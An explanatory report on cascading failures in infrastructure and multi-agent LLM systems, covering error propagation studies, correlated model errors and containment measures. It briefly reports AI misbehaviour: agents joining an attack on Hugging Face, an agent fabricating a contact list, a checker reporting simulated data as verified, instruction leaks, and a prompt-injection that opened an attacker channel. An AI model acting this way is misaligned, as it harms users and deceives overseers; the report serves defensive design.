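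Engineers call this an alarm flood. The American standard ISA-18.2 sets the threshold at more than ten alarms in ten minutes per operator. If the two operators at Milford Haven had split the alarms equally, each would have received almost 13 times that many. The British guide EEMUA 191 likewise treats about ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major disturbance as manageable.

A cascade tends to produce such a flood because every component that fails can set off its own alarm. If the shop's database stops, the payment servers report errors, the website reports timeouts, and the load balancer reports failed health checks. All these alarms are correct, but only one concerns the cause. People add their own messages. Microsoft's engineers exchanged 11,000 during the November 2026 outage, roughly one every eight seconds if spread over a full day.

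### Minutes that nuclear designers don't count on

Nuclear engineers assume that operators need time before they can respond usefully to an accident. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times for operators' actions in a plant's safety analysis. The analysis may not rely on operators in the first minutes of an accident, so automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe. German practice extends this period to 30 minutes.

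Under the rule, operators may still act sooner, but designers can't rely on them to make the right choice under pressure when proving that a plant is safe. The operators at Three Mile Island acted early and made the wrong choice, cutting back the cooling water that the reactor needed.

Even 30 minutes would be too short for most of the software failures in the table. Google's engineers diagnosed their fault in that time, but AWS's needed 50 minutes and Cloudflare's over two hours. The comparison is a little unfair to the software engineers, because nuclear operators train for accidents that designers have already analysed and have written procedures for each. AWS's engineers had no procedure for the stuck lease system and took almost two hours to work out a safe repair.

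### Do cascades outrun people?

In the AWS, Cloudflare, Google and Iberian incidents, the failure initially spread too fast for people to respond. Microsoft's gateway failed more slowly. An engineer who knew the cause at 16:20 would have had over an hour to hold back traffic, but nobody knew it until after midnight. The FAA acted in time to protect aircraft in flight, but far too late to prevent the disruption.

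Recovery took hours in all six. Seven other large cloud outages in 2026 lasted about 5 to 22 hours, according to tracking-service data in Financial Express. Five of the seven began with power or cooling problems, so they are weak evidence about software faults. Both sets also leave out failures that engineers stopped early, because few people write about those. Even some well-known outages are short. Another Cloudflare outage, on 5 December, affected about 28% of its web traffic, and engineers ended it in about 25 minutes by reversing a change they had just made (Cloudflare, 2025).

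During the long recoveries, people made choices that the automatic systems couldn't make or had got wrong. AWS's engineers switched off automatic failover, and Microsoft's engineers restricted automatic rerouting. Knight's staff also used their judgement, but made the loss larger. Experience with a system doesn't guarantee a good decision when information is poor and every minute adds to the damage.

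The table also understates how much time people had, because its times start at the first visible harm. Isolated Microsoft servers failed in the hours before the outage, Spain's grid oscillated in the half hour before the blackout, and Knight's first e-mail arrived 89 minutes before trading began. Most weak signals like these lead to nothing, and a team that investigated all of them would have little time for other work. Knight's e-mails were easier to judge than most, since each one named a function that the firm had abandoned in 2003 and meant to delete that week.

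## How AI agents pass errors to one another

When one AI agent sends another a false statement, there may be no error report, like the e-mails at Knight, to alert anyone.

Most AI agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to write text from huge amounts of existing text. Suppose the shop uses two agents during an outage. The first reads the alarms and writes, "The database has run out of disk space." The real problem is that the payment servers have no free connections, but the second agent reads the message and deletes old files. If the first agent had crashed, the second would have received nothing, and a timeout would have shown that something was wrong. The false message instead arrives promptly, in good English and in the right format, and no automatic test in the shop compares the diagnosis with the facts.

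In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that agents do best in software engineering, where a program can check the result and mistakes show up quickly. A qualified person has to check legal work. In long-term planning, nothing shows whether a plan was the best one, and an early mistake affects every later step. Diagnosing an outage seems closer to planning, since several explanations can fit the same alarms.

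### What counts as adopting an error

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent adopts an error when it uses a false statement as a premise for its own work. The agent's output may directly imply the statement, or it may reach a conclusion that would not hold without it. An agent that quotes the statement to reject it has not adopted it. The shop's second agent might never mention disk space, but it has adopted the error because it has no reason to delete files unless the disk is full.

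The definition covers statements that contradict the facts and statements that the agent's own evidence doesn't support. If an agent attributes a claim to the logs and the logs don't contain it, that counts as an error even if the claim is true.

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes when one agent passes an answer to another: the receiving agent adopts an error, corrects an error, or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Agents can also copy one another's behaviour. In July 2026, many of the agents in an OpenAI security test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates such models.

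### A model of the spread

Xie and colleagues' model works in rounds. In each round, every agent reads the messages of certain other agents. β is the chance that one agent with the false statement gets a reader to adopt it, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it again. If s is the probability that an agent has adopted the statement, its probability in the next round is:

s(next) = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × P

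If an agent reads k other agents that have all adopted a statement, the chance P that at least one of them passes it on is 1 − (1 − β)^k, where β is the chance that any one of them does. With β at 0.37, the agent has a 37% chance of adopting the statement from one other agent and an 84% chance if four others repeat it. The formula treats these as four independent chances, even when all four agents got the statement from the same place and have no further evidence for it.

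While few agents have the statement, it tends to spread if:

β × ρ > δ

This condition plays the same role as R > 1 in the branching model. ρ is calculated from the map of which agents read which. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 2 for a coordinator that exchanges messages with four workers.

To fit the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless code word and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. The fitted β was 0.37 when all the agents read one another and 0.92 in a one-way chain. The model's curves match the counts closely, but this is weak evidence for the model, because many different models with two adjustable parameters can fit four points. Repeating a code word is also a much smaller step than relying on a false premise.

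The condition also fails to predict spread in one-way chains. In such a chain, ρ is always zero, because it measures growth around loops and nothing returns to an earlier agent. Yet the code word reached 92% of the agents in one of these chains. The condition can show whether a statement will build up as agents exchange messages, but a statement can pass down a line without building up. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a theoretical aid and don't claim that it predicts risk accurately.

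### One false notice in six agent systems

Their main experiments used six software frameworks for building teams of agents. Each team had three or four agents, with roles such as architect, programmer and reviewer. The researchers gave the first agent standing instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved. They then tracked how many agents relied on the notice.

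| Network | How messages travel | Framework | Agents with the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent works from earlier agents' output | LangChain | 89.2% |
| | | MetaGPT | 100% |
| Star | A coordinator exchanges messages with workers | LangGraph | 100% |
| | | CrewAI | 100% |
| Mesh | All agents read a shared conversation | AutoGen | 100% |
| | | CAMEL | 100% |

In the chains, the error spread one agent at a time. In the stars, it spread to the workers as soon as the coordinator had it, and in the meshes it reached every agent within three messages. Reviewers didn't reliably stop it.

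In the star networks, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent, but one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. This was because the other workers could get the error only through the coordinator.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time, since later work builds on them. This is plausible, but their measurement doesn't establish it. They counted the rounds of contaminated work before a correction, and the count rose from 1.0 when they intervened at the second step to 3.9 when they intervened at the sixth. A later correction almost always follows more contaminated work, whether or not that work is hard to repair.

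The near-total spread also depended on placing the false notice in the agents' standing instructions. Developers build agents to follow these instructions, so a false notice there has unusual authority. When the researchers instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final product, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. Presenting the same claim as company policy or an urgent security measure raised the figure to between 77% and 100% in five of the frameworks, and to between 32% and 52% in CrewAI. How far a false statement spreads therefore seems to depend heavily on how official it looks, as well as on the network.

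### A filter on the messages

Xie and colleagues propose a program that intercepts messages between agents, splits each one into individual claims, and compares these with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The program forwards claims that follow from the record. It returns claims that contradict the record to the sender, with the evidence against them and an instruction to rewrite. It treats the rest as uncertain and handles them according to its setting. The fast setting forwards them with a warning, the balanced one verifies those from influential agents such as coordinators, and the strict one verifies them all.

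The table gives averages over three frameworks and all three ways of presenting the false claim. Tokens are the small pieces of text that an LLM processes, so their number indicates cost.

| Method | Final product free of the error | Also usable | Tokens per good result | Seconds per good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
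| Filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The table includes a "usable" column because a defence can also prevent infection by stopping the work. An existing guard program that judged whole messages kept the error out of 79% of final products, but only 11% of its runs ended with a product that was both free of the error and usable.

The filter needed to block false claims to be effective. A version that looked for them but didn't send them back protected 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and used more tokens than any other version in that comparison.

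The averages somewhat overstate the protection because a third of the attacks used the bare claim, which seldom did harm anyway. In LangGraph, the fast setting protected only 58.3% of runs when the claim looked like company policy. In a LangGraph test, the fast setting cut β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents with the error fell from 80% to 18%. But β × ρ was still above δ, which was zero, so under the fitted model the error would have kept spreading in a longer run.

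The filter also checked claims against a collection of facts that the researchers had compiled themselves. An operator has no such collection during a new kind of outage.

### An experiment in which errors shrank

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found the opposite tendency. A hallucination is a plausible statement by an LLM that is false or unsupported. The researchers asked chains of two or three agents to write about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They planted no errors in the main experiment. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers and wrote a new version.

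The researchers split each answer into single claims and scored it between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more hallucination. In the 250 chains with three agents, the average fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. (This doesn't mean that 27% of the final claims were false. The score combines how closely claims resemble a set of reference facts with another model's judgement of them.)

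They also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next. Of the changes they classified, 35.2% were corrections and 19.4% made a false claim less wrong. In 21.3% of cases the false claim survived unchanged, and in 7.3% it got worse. Agents deleted another 11.4% of claims, and in 3.8% of cases they spoiled or removed a correct claim.

These deletions help explain why factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. An answer with fewer claims can have fewer hallucinations and still be less informative. Letting a single model look up documents gave a worse hallucination score than the chain but higher accuracy, at 0.815.

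The three agents ran on different models, so the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 may overstate the chain's effect. The average for each model exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3 last. Part of the improvement may have occurred because LLaMA-3 scores better on this measure.

Another test with different orders helps separate the two effects. GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, depending on the order of the other two. It had averaged about 0.418 when it went first, so going later seems to help, but less than the main comparison suggests.

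### Whether the findings conflict

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Xie and colleagues | Jamshidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Data analysis, mathematics, and questions that require looking things up | Explaining well-known topics |
| Source of the error | The researchers planted it | The models made it themselves |
| Measure | Share of agents that rely on one statement | Average score of all claims in an answer |
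| Network | Chains, stars and meshes of agents with different roles | Chains in which each agent rewrites the same answer |

The most important difference is probably whether the receiving agent can recognise the error. All three models learned about photosynthesis in training, so they can use that knowledge to correct a mistake about chloroplasts. They can't tell from general knowledge whether a company moved its data last week, so an agent that reads an official notice about the move has little choice but to believe it or look for other evidence.

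The two results are also compatible, given how each was measured. If ten of an answer's twenty claims are false and a chain of agents corrects nine of them, the answer's average score improves greatly, but the remaining false claim may still reach every agent and determine the final action. The experiments roughly agree where they are most alike. The bare false claims in *From Spark to Fire* mostly died out, as ordinary mistakes often did in the chains of writers.

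This gives some reason to expect the shop's agents to correct a wrong statement about how databases work in general. A wrong statement about the current state of the shop's own database is more dangerous, because agents can check it only by looking at the database.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, offer a way to predict which tendency will dominate in a given system. They measure how each agent responds to errors in its input, then combine these measurements to estimate how errors will affect the final answer. In tests with six team designs and three models from the Qwen family, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. A statistical model that predicted the results directly had a correlation of 0.47. If this holds for other models, operators could learn a good deal by testing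 agents before connecting them.

### Coordinators as checkpoints

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget for each. The study tested 260 combinations of team design, model and task.

One study measured errors in the agents' working records and found that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. The study credits the coordinator with catching mistakes before they enter the final result. The 17.2 figure can't show how often agents adopted one another's errors, because the independent agents never read one another's messages. Their separate mistakes reached the combined answer unchecked.

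This is consistent with the finding that a star network is most vulnerable at its centre, because a coordinator can stop one worker's error from reaching the others and still pass its own error to every worker, as LangGraph's coordinator did. A team that relies on a coordinator therefore needs something else to check the coordinator.

More agents didn't reliably produce better work. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on a financial task that divides easily into parts, but every kind of team did worse on planning tasks whose steps depend on one another, by as much as 70%. The statistical model that summarises these results explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is a rough guide to any particular system.

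### Ninety-five failed runs

The experiments planted errors or used short chains. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead examined complete records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on multi-step research questions. For each run, they identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure and traced it to the end of the run.

The median run had five hops between the origin of the error and the visible symptom, and the range was two to eight. A hop is one reuse of the wrong information by an agent, sometimes within its own notes, so five hops are not necessarily five messages between agents. Often, a false belief in one agent's plan passed to a second agent and led to an action. In ten runs, the error was there from the start because a manager agent gave its team a garbled or altered version of the task.

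Half of the errors in the larger of the two collections appeared in roughly the first fifth of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 41 of these 68, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

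An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same false belief and got stuck again. Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the fault was in the plan or the task description and would have been restored too.

These figures can't show how often errors spread, because the sample contains only failed runs. Suppose agents make an early mistake in 1,000 runs. If they correct it in 900, the other 100 fail, and the mistake will have reached the end in every failure studied. The same is true if they correct it in only 100 and 900 fail. The sample also overrepresents runs in which agents ignored evidence, because agents that act on such evidence are more likely to finish the task, and successful runs are excluded.

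Another weakness of the analysis is that an LLM classified the errors from the records, and no human systematically checked its work. In 59% of the runs where the researchers could compare the two, the LLM placed the error's origin within one step of an earlier human judgement, although the humans had answered a slightly different question.

### Agents that share the same mistakes

Two agents can also make the same false statement without either getting it from the other. If they run on the same model, this is a common-cause failure, like that of the shop's two payment servers. It is hard to tell from adoption when all an operator has is the agents' messages. (Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by planting a specific statement that the models were unlikely to invent.)

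Using models from different companies does less to prevent shared errors than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models in a set of 71 both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

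Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. An operator who picks the two most accurate models available may therefore be picking two that make similar mistakes.

Random choice is a fairly low standard, though, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and an incorrect answer key would make two correct models appear to share a mistake. Even so, when the researchers used one model to judge others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

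A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. An agent carries out a task in ten steps, with a 2% chance of a mistake at each. Any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, so the task fails with probability:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18, or 18%

If a second agent checks every step and catches 80% of mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected mistake falls to 0.4% per step, and the task fails 4% of the time.

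But suppose the checker has the same blind spot for 60% of the mistakes and catches none of those. It then catches 80% of the remaining 40%, or 32% of all mistakes, and the task fails 13% of the time. The 60% is an assumption; the similar figure for the 71 models measures how often two wrong answers match.

| Arrangement | Mistakes left per step | Task fails |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 2% | 18% |
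| Checker catches 80% of mistakes | 0.4% | 4% |
| Same checker, with the same blind spot for 60% of mistakes | 1.36% | 13% |
| Any number of checkers with that blind spot | at least 1.2% | at least 11% |
| Checker catches 80% but spoils 1% of correct steps | 1.38% | 13% |

Adding more checkers with the same blind spot hardly helps, because none of them can catch the 60% of errors that fall within it. The checker in the last row has no blind spot, but it does as much harm by occasionally "correcting" steps that were right. It has many more chances to do this than to fix an error, since 98% of the steps it reads are correct.

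A checker built on a different model may not solve the shop's problem if it reads the same alarms and confident diagnosis. A ten-line program that measures free space on the database's disk would be more useful. It can fail too, but probably not for the same reason as the agent that wrote the diagnosis.

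## Design measures that limit the spread

A program that measures free disk space can catch one false diagnosis, but nobody can write such a check for every possible fault. Engineers also limit how far a fault can spread, whatever its cause. Each measure blocks only some of the routes a fault can take, and most can cause new problems if misconfigured.

### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits retries to a share of a program's traffic. *Handling Overload*, another chapter of Google's handbook, describes a client that attempts each request at most three times and retries only while retries make up less than 10% of everything it sends. If a data centre is refusing most requests, the three-attempt limit alone lets traffic grow to almost three times its normal level. Adding the 10% budget keeps traffic to about 1.1 times the normal level.

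A 10% retry budget would have prevented the retry storm in the worked example, where a server with room for 35 requests a step received 30 new ones. If retries can't exceed a tenth of all requests, the total can't exceed 30/0.9, or about 33 a step. The server would catch up, though it would need about 120 steps to clear a queue of 200. In the shop example, a 10% budget in each of the three programs would limit one press of the "buy" button to an average of 1.4 database requests, instead of 64.

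Google also allows retries only from the layer directly above an overloaded service. Each request carries a count of its earlier attempts. Many repeated requests suggest that neighbouring servers are overloaded too, so a server that receives them returns an error with an instruction not to retry.

By default, AWS's programming tools limit retries without needing a set percentage. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, each retry uses tokens from a limited supply, and successful requests refill it. When most requests fail, the tokens run out and the retries stop.

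A retry budget works less well when failures are random. If 20% of attempts fail by chance, a 10% budget allows retries for only about half of the failed requests, even though most retries would succeed. A budget also does not limit new requests, a weakness that exponential backoff shares (Brooker, 2022).

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service for a set time, which keeps the failure from spreading to the caller. *Napkin Problem 11* describes a breaker that opens after a few timeouts and makes every call fail immediately for the next 15 seconds. It then lets one request through as a test and opens again if that fails. While the breaker is open, the caller needs a fallback. For example, a website that can't reach its record of who is logged in can treat everyone as logged out.

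During the shop's sale, ten purchases arrived every second and each held a website slot for thirty seconds, so they filled all 300. A breaker set to trip after three timeouts would have opened after about thirty seconds, just as the slots ran out. New purchases would then fail immediately, and those already waiting would release their slots over the next thirty seconds. With a timeout of three seconds instead of thirty, purchases would never hold many more than 30 slots.

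One wrong setting can undo most of the breaker's protection. If the breaker let every purchase through after each 15-second pause, instead of just one, the first of them would take another thirty seconds to time out. Purchases would keep holding between half and all of the slots. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, warns that a slightly misconfigured breaker can be as bad as none.

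A circuit breaker can also turn a partial failure into a complete one. *Circuit Breakers Are Not Enough* quotes this objection from Brooker and gives the example of a database divided by customers' names, where only the part for names from A to H is overloaded. If the breaker opens, customers such as Jane and Tracy lose a service that was working for them, and if it stays closed, it does nothing to reduce the overload. A separate breaker for each part would solve this, but the caller would then need to know how the database is divided.

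Brooker (2022) compared circuit breakers with token buckets as ways to limit retries. A circuit breaker adds no load when most requests fail, but it can switch back and forth between allowing and blocking retries. A token bucket avoids this and seems to work better at low failure rates, but it adds some load at high ones.

### Load shedding

Load shedding protects a server against both surges and retries. At Google, each request carries one of four levels of importance, and an overloaded server refuses the lowest level first. *Handling Overload* recommends setting the level as close to the user as possible and passing it down through every layer. A request can be urgent but unimportant. For example, search suggestions have to appear while someone is typing, but little harm results if they don't appear at all.

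Refusing a request takes work too. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second, and refusing one takes a fifth as much work as answering it.

| Requests per second | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 125 | 75 |
| 300 | 250 | 50 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 |

At five times its capacity, the server is fully occupied with refusals. Google's clients therefore hold back some requests themselves. Each client counts how many requests it tried to make in the last two minutes and how many the server accepted. It drops a new request before sending it with probability:

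p = (requests − K × accepted) / (requests + 1)

In Google's client-side throttling, a client drops some requests before sending them to an overloaded server. It drops each new request with probability p = (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1), where requests and accepts are recent counts and K is a setting. If the result is negative, the client sends everything. With K at 2, if the server accepted 300 of the last 1,000 requests, p is about 0.4. The client then sends about 600 of the next 1,000, and if the server still accepts 300, it refuses one request for each it accepts. With K at 1.1, it would refuse only one for every ten it accepts. Google generally prefers 2, because clients that send more requests find out sooner when the server's condition changes.

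A fixed limit on traffic can be far too high once servers have failed. In an example from Google, a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second starts to crash at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 won't stop the crashes, because if only a tenth of the servers are working, they can handle only about 1,000. After the October 2025 outage, AWS decided to base one such limit on the length of the waiting queue instead.

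Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* warns that a limit at one point may protect one component while shifting the overload to others. Load shedding is also rarely needed, so its code may no longer work in an emergency. Google suggests regularly running a few servers close to overload to keep that code in use.

### Cells

If a service divides its users equally among twenty cells, each a self-contained copy of the system, a fault that stays inside one cell affects only 5% of users. This division limits the damage from almost any kind of fault, including ones nobody anticipated, but every cell needs its own spare capacity.

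The invented service from the discussion of overload has 100 servers that do the work of 70 fully busy ones and fail above 90% utilisation. As a single pool, it survives the loss of 22 servers. If it is divided into twenty cells of five, each cell does the work of 3.5 fully busy servers. A cell that loses one server runs at 87.5% utilisation, but losing a second overloads it. If each server is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, there is about a 2% chance at any moment that some cell has lost at least two. The single pool would practically never lose 23. Adding a sixth server to every cell would let each one survive two losses, but would bring the total to 120 servers.

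Cells fail to contain a fault when they share something. On 20 September 2015, a brief network disruption disconnected some storage servers in AWS's DynamoDB database. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* explains that these servers then requested lists of the data they were responsible for from a central metadata service. The lists had grown much longer because customers had adopted a new kind of index, and many arrived too late. Servers that didn't receive their lists in time stopped accepting customers' requests and retried. The retries slowed the metadata service's responses to servers that the disruption hadn't touched, and many of those stopped accepting requests too. Within 18 minutes, about 55% of customers' requests were failing.

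The metadata service was too busy to process the engineers' commands to add capacity, so they had to pause the storage servers' requests first. AWS then planned to split the service into many instances, each responsible for some of the storage servers.

Shared updates can also carry a fault across cell boundaries. A faulty file that reaches all twenty cells in the same minute affects every user, so a staged rollout should update one cell at a time.

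Failover between cells is harder to judge because it can spread the failure. If twenty cells each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, moving all its users to one neighbour raises that neighbour's load to 140%. Spreading them across the other nineteen raises each cell's load to only about 74%, which is safe unless those users' requests caused the failure. In that case, spreading them exposes every cell, much as rerouting defeated the partitions in Microsoft's gateway. When operators don't know why a cell failed, leaving 5% of users without service may be safer.

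### Limits on automatic removal

Automatic systems that remove broken servers can also remove working ones. In October 2025, health checks at AWS took healthy capacity out of service. AWS then announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger failover (*Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*). AWS didn't publish the size of the limit, but the invented service shows how an engineer might choose one.

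That service can lose 22 of its 100 servers, so suppose automation may remove at most 20. If a faulty health check marks 40 healthy servers as failed, 80 stay in use and run at 87.5% of capacity. Without the limit, only 60 would remain, and the load would be 117% of their capacity.

If the 40 servers really are dead, the limit keeps 20 of them in use, and a quarter of requests fail until somebody steps in. That is still better than a collapse. But if clients retry the failed requests, even a 10% retry budget pushes the working servers to about 97% of capacity, past the point where they fail. Engineers therefore need to choose the removal limit and the retry budget together.

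Automation needs a limit on the total number of servers it can remove, as well as on how fast it removes them. AWS's monitoring took 82 minutes to detect the problem with the health checks. Automation limited to one server a minute could have removed 82 servers in that time. The limit also has to be shared by all the programs that can remove capacity. If three programs may each remove 20 servers, together they can remove 60.

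### Static stability

A system has static stability if it keeps working in its last good state when it loses its control plane. Existing virtual machines kept running throughout the October 2025 outage, but for hours customers could not reliably start new ones.

Customers could rely on this only if they already had enough machines. Suppose a service needs 100 servers and runs in three data centres. With 50 servers in each, it can lose one data centre and still have the 100 it needs. With 34 in each, it costs almost a third less, but after losing a data centre it has to start 32 more servers, perhaps at the same time as every other customer.

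The last good state also has to stay valid until the outage ends. Suppose login credentials are valid for 12 hours and each machine renews its own at the last moment. In an outage of 2 hours 37 minutes, as long as DynamoDB's, about 22% of the credentials would expire. If every machine renewed after six hours instead, none would expire, because each credential would have at least six hours left when the outage started. Redshift's long recovery in October 2025 began with expired credentials.

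In the 2015 outage, AWS's queue service had a stored copy of the information it needed, but had to refresh it often. When engineers shut off traffic to DynamoDB to repair it, the refreshes stopped and the queue service began to fail. Customers also had trouble logging in to AWS's control panel, because each login made a call that depended on DynamoDB. The login could proceed without an answer, but the timeout was so long that people waited tens of seconds. Programmers had already shortened the timeout in a newer version that wasn't yet in use.

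### Automatic pauses in financial markets

Exchanges have used automatic pauses for decades, with mixed results. The best-known success is a five-second halt during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission described the halt in a joint report that year.

At 2:32 PM, a large trader started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an index of big American companies, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

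Individual shares did much worse. Many trading firms had programs that paused automatically after sharp price movements, and when enough of them paused, hardly any buyers were left and some shares traded for a cent. Unlike the exchange's halt, which stopped buyers and sellers together, the firms' separate pauses removed buyers from a market that stayed open. Each firm protected itself sensibly, as the data centres did when they disconnected from the American grid in 2024. The timing of the recovery is strong evidence that the five-second halt helped, though one episode can't prove that the halt caused it.

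China's experience in January 2016 was worse. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes if a leading index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both limits. It did so again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the market opened, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

One explanation is a magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being trapped, which brings the halt closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that prices can become more volatile as they approach the limit. China's two limits were also so close together that after the first halt everyone knew the second was near. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the halts may not have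 been the only cause.

American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the main index falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. In March 2020 the index reached the first limit on four days but never reached the second. The exchanges' own review concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The wider gap between the American limits may be one reason, although the two countries' markets differ in many other ways.

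### Which measures carry over to AI agents

Most of these measures have an equivalent for the shop's second agent, which acts on the first agent's diagnosis. The settings in the table are invented.

| Measure | Possible setting | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on actions | One server restart every five minutes | Ten agents each stay within their own limit |
| Narrow credentials | May restart payment servers but not change the database | The agent asks another agent with wider access |
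| Spending cap | £200 a day for extra servers | One agent uses up a cap that several share |
| Reversible operations | Deleted files stay in a holding area for a week | E-mails and payments have already left the shop |
| Separate backups | Copies in an account that no agent can reach | The latest copy already contains the damage |

In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues list similar controls, including caps on the number of agents and on how often agents call other services, permissions that narrow each time one agent delegates to another, and periods in which people can cancel a transaction. These controls are still proposals for agents, because Reid and colleagues write that they "could in principle" work but don't measure how well they contain a fault.

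Credential checks need less testing than some of the other proposals, because a database that requires the right credentials for deletion will block an agent without them as reliably as any other program. The agent may still be able to get the same result by a permitted route. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent with wide permissions may accept a request from an agent without them as if it were properly authorised. They recommend checking permission again before every important action.

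In one example, a company mistakenly lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only once, at the start of several days of negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller can hold the company to the deal, so the purchase is much harder to undo than a wrong setting on one of the company's own machines.

Agents may not follow their instructions, which is a reason to put limits in the surrounding software instead. In one test that Reid and colleagues cite, models that summarised meetings leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases even when instructed to protect it. Researchers have also tested controls on messages, such as a filter by Xie and colleagues that greatly reduced the spread of planted errors. That result doesn't show what happens when a false statement gets past the filter and an agent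 acts on it.

Cells for agents have the same weaknesses as cells for servers. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and a file system. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The agents ran on models from different companies, but they shared files, so the error could still spread between them.

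An agent can also open a new connection by itself, which a diagram of the permitted connections would not show. Reid and colleagues report that the security firm Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent set up a new chat channel through which an attacker's program could reach it.

Static stability should mostly not carry over to agents. A web server that loses its control plane should keep serving pages, but an agent that loses its supervisor may continue a task that nobody wants any more. Reid and colleagues suggest that shutting down a supervising agent should also shut down the agents it started, and that agents should stop on their own after a set time. Short-lived permissions are also a safeguard for agents, although they are a weakness in ordinary servers.

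Market-wide halts are the hardest measure to copy. An exchange can stop all trading in a contract because every order passes through it, but no single operator can stop all the agents that many companies run across many websites. Reid and colleagues note that it is unclear whether an operator that tried would have legal protection. They suggest compulsory delays before transactions take effect, which would slow a rush of shopping agents to the same cheap supplier. This seems more practical, since each marketplace could impose its own delay.

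### When every wrong action succeeds

An ordinary circuit breaker opens when too many requests fail, so it can miss harmful actions that succeed. Suppose a breaker opens when half of an agent's last 20 actions have failed. The shop's second agent wrongly concludes that the disk is full and deletes 5,000 old files. The file system reports each deletion as a success, so the failure rate stays at zero and the breaker never opens. The agents in AI Village could also create and open their empty file without an error message.

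Knight Capital's faulty program was not an AI agent, but its orders also succeeded. The stock market accepted and filled them by the million, so a count of failures would have revealed little. The account's $2 million limit would have worked if anyone had connected it to the program, since Knight bought and sold that much in about a second on average.

A breaker for agents therefore has to measure the effects of their actions. The shop could stop its agent after 100 deleted files in one day, or after any change that affects more than 5% of products. It could also compare the result with an independent measurement such as free disk space. These limits will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and an agent that deletes 90 files a day will never trigger the first one.

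Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the thresholds of some breakers so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. Secrecy might also weaken a magnet effect like the one in markets. But companies can't design their agents to respect limits they don't know, and will discover those limits only when a breaker trips.

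## Who should act first: people, fixed automation or AI agents

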